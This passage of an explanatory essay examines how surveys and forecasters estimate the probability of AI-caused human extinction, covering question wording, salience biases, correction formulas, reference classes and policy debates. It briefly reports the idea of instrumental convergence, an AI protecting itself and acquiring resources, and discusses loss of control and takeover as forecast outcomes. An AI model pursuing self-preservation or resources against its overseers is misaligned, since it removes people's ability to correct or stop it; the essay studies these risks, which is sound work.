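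The institute then asked the same people the question in a different form. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for odds, after the examples | Percentage answer ÷ odds answer |
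|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The examples contained no information about AI, so people had no new reason to think it safer. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the new form of the question reduced both estimates by roughly the same enormous factor. Primary bias similarly affects rare hazards whether or not they are dramatic. The experiment strongly supports the view that people can't put numbers on any remote danger, but it doesn't support the view that films have made AI in particular look too dangerous.

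The answers given as odds aren't obviously more accurate. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction over 78 years is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year, and a species facing that risk would last more than a billion years on average. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. People are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, but probably not enough to justify a thousandfold difference. The 5% answer could still be far too high.

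### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that people give higher answers when asked for a percentage. They mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the numbers usually lie between 5% and 95%, so 1% or 2% may be the smallest figure that naturally comes to mind. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was optimistic but put it at about 15%.

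Another possible explanation is that the examples pulled answers downwards. In the 1978 study of causes of death, people who heard about 50,000 car deaths gave higher estimates than people who heard about 1,000 electrocutions. A list of probabilities that goes down to a newborn's chance of becoming president could likewise suggest that the right answer is near the bottom.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its data can't separate the two effects. A study could separate them by randomly assigning people to four groups that answer in percentages or in odds, with or without examples. New participants would be better, because people who are asked the same question twice may conclude that the researchers didn't like their first answer.

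Or perhaps neither number is a real estimate. People may simply think that extinction is very unlikely and pick a number that conveys this, which is 2% on a percentage scale and one of the smallest examples when they are given a list. The institute tested this in a follow-up by cutting the lowest examples, and several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly miscalibrated or just trying to tell the researchers that the risk is very low. But if people choose this way, the same person will answer 1 in 10 million with one list and 1 in 300,000 with a shorter one, and the difference will reflect only the researchers' choice of examples.

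People also disagree about which numbers match which words. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guide to its own phrases, "exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 1%, and "unlikely" means 0 to 33%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on how people respond to those phrases, points out that people's own translations of them vary notably, both within and between studies. If the public's answers were translations of "very unlikely," they are decent evidence that most people thought extinction improbable, but almost no evidence about whether they would have put it at one in a hundred or one in a million.

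### Testing the question on dangers with known odds

Researchers can test which wording gives better answers by asking about rare events with good statistics, which they can't do with questions about AI. Karger tried this on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer is about 1 in 50,000.

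The example raised Rodriguez's estimate, whereas the list of examples had lowered the public's. It improved the estimate because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. This is one person answering one question, but it suggests that an example helps when people can reason from it to the event they are estimating. It isn't clear how anyone would reason from lightning to AI.

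Atanasov was leading a larger experiment of this kind when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. With forecasts in from a few hundred people, some ways of asking were producing more accurate estimates of unlikely events than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. He also proposed testing ways of asking on progressively harder cases. For example, lightning deaths next year have an excellent base rate, but that rate is less relevant to deaths fifty years from now because technology will change. If a way of asking still works as the base rate becomes less useful, there is some reason to trust it where no base rate exists.

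In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans after the tournament, Morris (2023) explained why estimates of small probabilities are so unstable. People usually ignore a very unlikely event, in effect treating its probability as zero, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking the question therefore changes what researchers want to measure. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters' judgments of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It was also trying out comparisons in which people say only whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike.

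These tests have a practical use even if nobody learns the true probability of extinction. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as 0.001%. Policy would then depend on a thousandfold difference that might be just noise.

A commenter on the post, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (is it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000?) and narrowing it down from there. Another, Vasco Grilo, focused on how forecasters understood extinction. The tournament defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require about 99.99994% of humanity to die. Grilo guessed that many forecasters were thinking of a disaster that kills 99% or 99.99%, which is much easier to bring about. Forecasters who did this would overestimate the probability of extinction even if they handled decimals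 well.

### Would experts move as far?

As of September 2024, the institute hadn't asked superforecasters or domain experts the odds question. The effect would probably be smaller for both, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and most of the experts already had views on these risks before the tournament. Participants were also willing to write percentages far below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030, so the percentage format didn't prevent very small answers.

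A smaller effect could still be large, though. The public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of about 600,000. If the experts' estimates fell by only the cube root of that factor, about 84, their median for AI extinction by 2100 would drop from 3% to about 0.04%, well below the superforecasters' 0.38%. The gap between the groups, which months of argument had failed to close, could disappear or reverse if one group were more sensitive to the format than the other. I doubt this would happen, but nobody can rule it out without asking both groups in the other format.

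Specialists do respond to wording in other forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI researchers about the timing of each advance in one of two ways. Some named the year by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person's answers to the two questions should match. For example, someone who thinks a machine has a 50% chance of writing a bestseller within 25 years should name a year 25 years away when asked for the 50% date.

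The researchers' answers differed between the two formats on every prediction question. They tended to expect a later date when they gave probabilities for fixed years than when they gave years for fixed probabilities. The survey team had no way of knowing which answers were right, so it averaged the two sets. Most of the probabilities were middling, and those should be easier to estimate than tiny ones.

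### The survey behind the 5% figure

AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey produced the often-quoted 5% median for "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." AI Impacts tried three wordings on different respondents.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
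| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

The last estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. A war fought with AI-designed weapons is another. Yet the researchers gave the narrower event a higher probability, as the Canadian students did with the Californian earthquake. Naming a mechanism probably made that event seem more likely.

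The doubled median overstates the difference. People favor round numbers and few choose an answer between 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about a fifth. All three questions asked for percentages, so they don't show how these researchers would answer in a 1-in-X format.

The wording mattered much more for dates. AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job, yet the second date is 69 years later. Anyone whose estimate of catastrophe depends on when powerful AI arrives could give quite different answers with one description in mind rather than the other.

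Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. Dietterich declined to take part and doubted that most participants were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would drive people extinct.

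Van Erven's complaint is reasonable, but a more specific question might have produced a higher estimate, since the version that named loss of control got the highest ones. Dietterich's refusal raises the separate problem of who answered. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and about one in seven responded. If people who found the questions silly didn't respond, the median is too high. But Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation only because it came from strangers and asked for more work, and that reason wouldn't bias the result in either direction. None of the critics offered a better estimate, so the evidence doesn't fully support *Scientific American*'s headline.

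Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously, and pointed to an essay she had written with arguments against expecting extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives lower expert estimates, with a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. But AI Impacts' main question set no deadline, and it counted humanity's permanent loss of power even if nobody died. The Institute's panel also includes many people who aren't AI researchers. The difference between 5% and 2% therefore can't be treated as a change of opinion.

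### Asking without mentioning extinction

An open question is a fairly direct test of salience because people have to come up with the danger themselves, whereas in a probability question the danger is already named.

For a 2026 preprint from University College London, Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and three colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by general misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

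That headline is wrong. The researchers named only their *greatest* worry, and someone who names misinformation may also worry about extinction. The answers were also so scattered that the four most common worries add up to only 37%. Extinction got about a quarter as many mentions as the most common worry. Some of the people who wrote "malicious use" may have been thinking of an engineered plague, which a forecaster might well count as an AI catastrophe.

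Questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement produce far higher numbers. The same article describes Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. People who have never come across one of the main arguments for a worry are unlikely to volunteer it, but they can still give it a probability when a researcher brings it up.

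The British public mentions AI more often. In the summer of 2024, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, but let people choose up to three dangers from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list (2024) | Picked from YouGov's list (2023) |
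|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the open survey named three dangers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two, so the percentages in the right-hand column should be lower. For most dangers they are. Nuclear war is an exception, partly because many people in the open survey wrote just "war," which Rethink Priorities counted separately. AI is the clearer exception, with almost twice as many people choosing it from a list as thought of it themselves.

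Rethink Priorities offered two possible explanations. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly until they see it on a pollster's list. Rethink Priorities found a little evidence on embarrassment in an American poll it ran in April 2023. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. It also asked people what share of the population would say so, on the theory that people are franker about others than about themselves. The median guess was about 13%. Either a few people were hiding their views, or people slightly overestimate how worried others are. Either way, embarrassment would not be the main reason for the British result.

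Open-ended questions have given similar figures elsewhere. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people included AI among their top three causes of extinction. When Americans in the April 2023 poll had to pick the most likely cause from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

Although those shares were small, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15% in another Rethink Priorities survey. The most common answer was around 1%. The college graduates in the tournament's survey had said 2% for the same outcome and deadline. When answers vary this widely, the median depends heavily on who takes part.

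A question's deadline and description also affect the answers. In the April 2023 poll, 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from about the same time that set no deadline, 44% called it somewhat or very likely. In a Monmouth University poll that described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines, but the two polls also offered different answer choices.

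### Naming something else and still saying 5%

If 100 AI researchers were all certain that criminals will use AI for fraud, and all thought there was a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction, all 100 might name fraud when an open-ended survey asked for their greatest worry. No one would then mention extinction. If another survey asked the same researchers for the probability of extinction, the median answer would be 5%, even though nobody had changed their mind or been inconsistent.

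Their answers would still be a little odd, because with eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than fraud could cause. Researchers who answered both questions this way might give distant dangers less weight, or think that worrying about extinction is somebody else's job. They might have named whatever came to mind first. Or they might not have meant 5% literally, as Dietterich suspected and as the public's switch to 1 in 30 million suggests for many laypeople. Putting the open question, the percentage and the odds to the same researchers, in random order, would help distinguish these explanations.

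The open-ended surveys are some evidence against the claim that Hollywood has made AI catastrophe the first thing people think of. Forty years after *The Terminator* came out, nine in ten British adults did not mention AI when they listed three ways humanity might end. All of these surveys came before Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and people may mention AI more often now. But if salience inflated the earlier estimates of extinction, much of that salience may have come from the pollster's own question.

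## Whether a known bias can correct an estimate of AI catastrophe

Critics of AI forecasts sometimes treat the psychology of risk as a refutation. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that experts who predict humanity's demise share everyone's cognitive biases, and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence. The more specific argument about frightening films has three steps:

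1. People overestimate dangers that are vivid and rare.
2. AI catastrophe is vivid and rare.
3. So people's estimates of AI catastrophe are too high.

Step 1 is only partly true. People overestimate rare causes of death, but the later studies found little sign that they overestimate dramatic ones more. Unlikely events happened less often than forecasters expected on Metaculus and apparently more often in the Good Judgment Project. Yudkowsky also describes an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which people gave too little probability to surprises. The participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Of 1,000 answers, 426 fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have.

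In step 2, "rare" can mean that something has never happened or that it has a low probability. AI catastrophe has never happened, but the bias applies to things whose true probability is low. The researchers who studied causes of death knew which ones were rare because they had the statistics. If AI catastrophe has a 30% chance by 2100, it isn't rare in the second sense, and the same bias could make estimates too low. A critic therefore has to assume that the probability is low to prove that the estimates are too high.

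The critic could instead call AI catastrophe rare because the estimates are low. The German data on causes of death would then support raising those estimates, because causes that people *judged* to be rare were more common, on average, than people thought.

The mirror argument runs from the lack of experience:

1. People underestimate dangers they have never experienced.
2. Nobody has experienced human extinction.
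3. So people's estimates of extinction are too low.

Step 2 is plainly true here, but it is equally true of extinction by alien invasion. Anyone who accepts the argument has to raise their estimate of every kind of extinction, however far-fetched.

The support for step 1 comes largely from uninsured homeowners on flood plains and from the experiments in which people sampled gambles. Nobody knows how likely the homeowners thought a flood was. Specialists who have read about AI extinction for years may be more like the students who read the odds and gave rare outcomes too much weight.

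### Biases in both directions

Yudkowsky's chapter, often cited for the mirror argument, describes biases that could push estimates either way. Journalists mention the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical precedent, a mistake Yudkowsky calls generalizing from fictional evidence. On the other hand, Finucane and colleagues found that telling people about a technology's benefits made them think it less risky, even though the information wasn't about risk. Somebody excited about AI curing diseases might therefore underestimate its dangers. Yudkowsky recalls once expecting more from AI than from any other technology and feeling no anxiety about it.

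People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, and extinction is such a case because any one of several causes would be enough.

Yudkowsky warns against using these findings to settle factual questions. A critic might call a novel about an asteroid strike morbid, but finding out how often asteroids hit the Earth takes astronomy and the historical record. "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" he asks. Knowing about biases can even make people worse at judging evidence. In experiments by Taber and Lodge on gun control and affirmative action, politically knowledgeable people were more prone to bias because they knew more facts they could use against arguments they disliked.

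Yet the chapter ends with a correction of the kind it warns about. When an expert says "a million to one" without statistics or a well-confirmed model, Yudkowsky suggests that the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He seems to base this on a study in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Those who gave odds of a million to one or more were right only 90% of the time.

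The rule turns the superforecasters' one-in-a-million chance of AI extinction by 2030 into almost 5%, and it would do the same to any other exotic disaster given the same odds. If an expert gave million-to-one odds against each of 100 such disasters this decade, the rule would predict that about five of them would happen. People who are wrong about homicide and suicide have misremembered a fact, and it isn't clear that their error rate applies to disasters without precedent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

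### A correction with invented numbers

Suppose we knew the exact form of the bias. Let *s* be the stated probability, *t* the true one and *c* the crossover, the probability at which the bias changes sign. People overestimate anything less likely than the crossover and underestimate anything more likely. Suppose the relation is

*s* ÷ *c* = √(*t* ÷ *c*)

An event 100 times less likely than the crossover then seems only 10 times less likely. Solving for the true probability gives *t* = *s*² ÷ *c*. The formula and the crossovers are invented, but the table applies them to the 2022 tournament's real median estimates of AI extinction by 2100.

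| Crossover | Experts' 3% becomes | Superforecasters' 0.38% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.014% |
| 3% | 3% | 0.048% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.4% |

The experts' estimate was more than three times too high if the crossover is 10%, but three times too low if it is 1%. We therefore can't tell which way to correct an estimate just from knowing that people compress probabilities. Whichever crossover we choose, the correction also widens the gap between the two groups from a factor of 8 to a factor of 62, because undoing a compression stretches every difference.

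The formula can also produce probabilities above 100%. With a crossover of 1%, the experts' 12% estimate of AI catastrophe becomes 144%. Applying the same rule to odds instead of probabilities avoids this and gives 65%, but there is no evidence that either version is right.

The crossover from the 1978 study can't be used to correct the experts' 3% estimate, because it would turn 3% into more than 20,000%. In that study, one group overestimated causes of death that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones. Among roughly 210 million Americans, 800 deaths a year is a yearly risk of about 1 in 260,000 per person.

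The conversion fails because a death rate and the probability of a single event are different things. Homicide kills thousands of people every year, so we can compare an estimate of its toll with a count. AI catastrophe will either happen by 2100 or not. The crossover also depended on the list of hazards and on the death toll mentioned in the instructions. A one-off event has no set list, and people's answers might drift toward a different average if we grouped AI catastrophe with elections and recessions than if we grouped it with asteroid strikes and alien invasions.

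The corrected estimate also depends on the unit of time. A 3% chance over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.039% a year. If we correct for the same supposed bias, with a crossover of 1%, the estimate by 2100 is about 9% when we correct the 3% figure directly, but about 0.12% when we correct the yearly figure.

Resolved forecasts would be a better source for estimating the crossover, since they are probabilities of single events. But the records from Metaculus and the Good Judgment Project differ on whether low forecasts are too high or too low, and neither includes any event like an AI takeover.

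### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

A different correction doesn't need any psychology. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really calculating it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

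P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The assumed rate of flaws is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists have also made mistakes when the stakes were high. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

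Their main example is the risk from particle accelerators. An analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the analysis after the accelerator had run for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find that their own planet has survived. This lends some support to the mirror argument, because it makes an uneventful past weaker evidence than it seems. But when Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the problem, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw didn't make the danger look larger.

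*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, almost any doubt about the reasoning matters more than the number.

The correction has much less effect on most estimates of AI catastrophe. Suppose each group in the tournament has a 10% chance of having reasoned badly, and that if a group did reason badly, the other group's median is right.

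| AI extinction by | Group | Original estimate | Estimate after allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.64% |
| 2100 | Domain experts | 3% | 2.7% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rises about twentyfold, while the estimates for 2100 change much less. These results depend partly on the invented 10% and on the assumption that the other group is right whenever the first is wrong. Ord and colleagues were writing about explicit calculations, whereas superforecasters give an overall judgment that may already allow for their own mistakes. Correcting that judgment could count the same doubt twice.

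Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that doubt could just as well lower an estimate. They agree that it could lower a high estimate, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Another is that nobody could rule out catastrophe from something as trivial as dropping a pencil. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million.

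Their rule is more careful than the common advice, described in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, to avoid extreme probabilities whenever we lack confidence in a model. Someone who rounded a lottery ticket's 1 in 100 million chance of winning up to 1% out of modesty would lose a lot of money on tickets.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say that forecasters can justify a probability with past frequencies, a trusted theory, or personal judgment. Car insurers use past frequencies. Astronomers can use theory for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Extinction from AI has neither a suitable record nor a suitable theory,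 so they consider the published estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers."

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't justify trusting these judgments. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer on the order of 100 million questions under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

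These numbers depend heavily on the setup. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores, and only 1% of the questions have a true probability below 1%. Under logarithmic scoring, fewer than 200,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and fewer than 2,000 if all the questions had true probabilities below 1%. Bigger errors are easier to catch. For example, a few hundred questions about independent one-in-a-million events would expose someone who gave them all 1%. But nobody can assemble a few hundred events that resemble an AI takeover, and a forecaster who is accurate about unlikely coups may still be wrong about AI.

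Narayanan and Kapoor offer several reasons why the estimates may be inflated, including selection among the people who study AI. Another is that logarithmic scoring penalizes tiny probabilities so heavily when the event happens that a forecaster with a range of estimates has an incentive to report one near the top. They explain in a footnote that the forecaster should report the mean of the range, though the median might be closer to what we think of as a "true belief."

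Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. The mean isn't inflated, because a one in three chance that the danger is 10% makes the overall chance of catastrophe at least 3.3%. The scoring rule therefore rewards the correct probability when it rewards the mean.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think anyone who wants to restrict freedom has to justify the numbers, and the people who cite high estimates want governments to restrict AI. One reader replied that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower than estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

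In *Big bang, low bar*, Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who bears the burden of proof. The essay quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares courts with emergency rooms. Courts try hard not to convict innocent people, even if some guilty people go free, while emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to have had one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI like a conviction, while Price treats AI catastrophe like a suspected heart attack and argues that we have to use rough expert probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times that. Bias in the estimates matters much less to people who accept this limit.

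Hickman, who worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and then for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible," a word that different readers will interpret differently. Numbers also let readers see how people would respond to evidence. Hickman imagines one person who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. After a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, the first might raise the estimate to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the second had expected such an attack.

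Hickman's real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some news outlets were predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. The forecast was useful, but troops were already at the border and the question had a near deadline, so its success is weak evidence that a forecast of extinction by 2100 is equally informative.

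Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to choose scenarios to prepare for, as defense planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. This use doesn't depend on the exact number. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) separates risk from uncertainty and discusses the limits on any estimate of AI doom. Neither position requires lowering an estimate because it might be biased, since an unreliable estimate could be too high or too low.

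### Which past cases count

Much of the disagreement between superforecasters and concerned experts is about the reference class. Superforecasters tend to start from the record of past technologies. People have feared many inventions, and none has killed a tenth of humanity. Concerned experts argue that this record doesn't apply, because no earlier invention could make plans or outthink the people who built it.

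Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed cases, so an event that has never happened in *n* cases gets a probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If we count 998 past technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe, the rule gives a 0.1% chance that the next one will. If we count only the 98 most important, the chance is 1%. If we count only eight that changed almost every part of life, as electricity did, it is 10%. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from which technologies we count.

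A forecaster can also combine reference classes. Suppose, using invented figures, that past technologies imply a 0.1% chance of extinction and the history of species that met a more intelligent competitor implies 50%. A forecaster who gives the second class a weight of about 6% arrives at the experts' 3%, and one who gives it about 0.6% arrives at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both think the first class is a much better guide and disagree only about how much weight to give the second.

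80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some skeptics still see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They therefore seem to treat the record of past technologies mainly as a reason to expect slow change. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give that record less weight.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all the proposed reference classes, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because we can't tell from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Hickman thinks the choice of reference class can still improve with experience. Over the next few years, we might learn whether AI's effects are more like those of search engines or of nuclear weapons.

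Salience may have influenced which history each side thought of first. That alone doesn't show that either side chose badly, because nobody knows how much weight each reference class deserves.

### Separating salience from argument and selection

AI experts chose their subject, think about it most days and have heard more of the arguments than superforecasters have. Comparing the two groups' estimates can't separate these influences, but an experiment could remove the effect of choosing the subject.

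Researchers could ask 400 superforecasters to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impact. They would then randomly assign each person to study one risk for 40 hours, with equally strong material on both sides, and ask everyone for all four estimates again.

An experiment could randomly assign people to study either asteroids or AI, so that selection couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If the asteroid group raised its estimate of an impact well above what astronomers' data support, spending time on a danger would seem to inflate estimates of its probability. If only the AI group raised its estimate of the danger it studied, the arguments about AI would be a better explanation. Half of each group could read the same material with vivid scenes added, to test whether vividness has an effect of its own.

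This experiment would measure how much salience changes an estimate, but not how far the estimate was from the truth to begin with. To measure that, researchers need events with known probabilities. Karger and colleagues propose training forecasters in simulated worlds, and researchers could use similar worlds to test for bias. They might build a simulated civilization that collapses in 0.5% of runs and show forecasters 200 uneventful years from one run. Some forecasters would read a vivid description of a possible collapse and others a plain one. Researchers could also vary the length of the uneventful history to test the mirror argument.

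Karger and colleagues favor a statistical model that separates bias, information and noise in people's forecasts. The model needs outcomes, which researchers could get by running a simulation thousands of times. It would count the effect of vivid descriptions as bias if they raised everyone's estimates whether or not a collapse was coming, and as information if they helped people tell dangerous worlds from safe ones. Applying the result to AI would still mean assuming that people judge a real threat to their lives in the same way as a simulated one.
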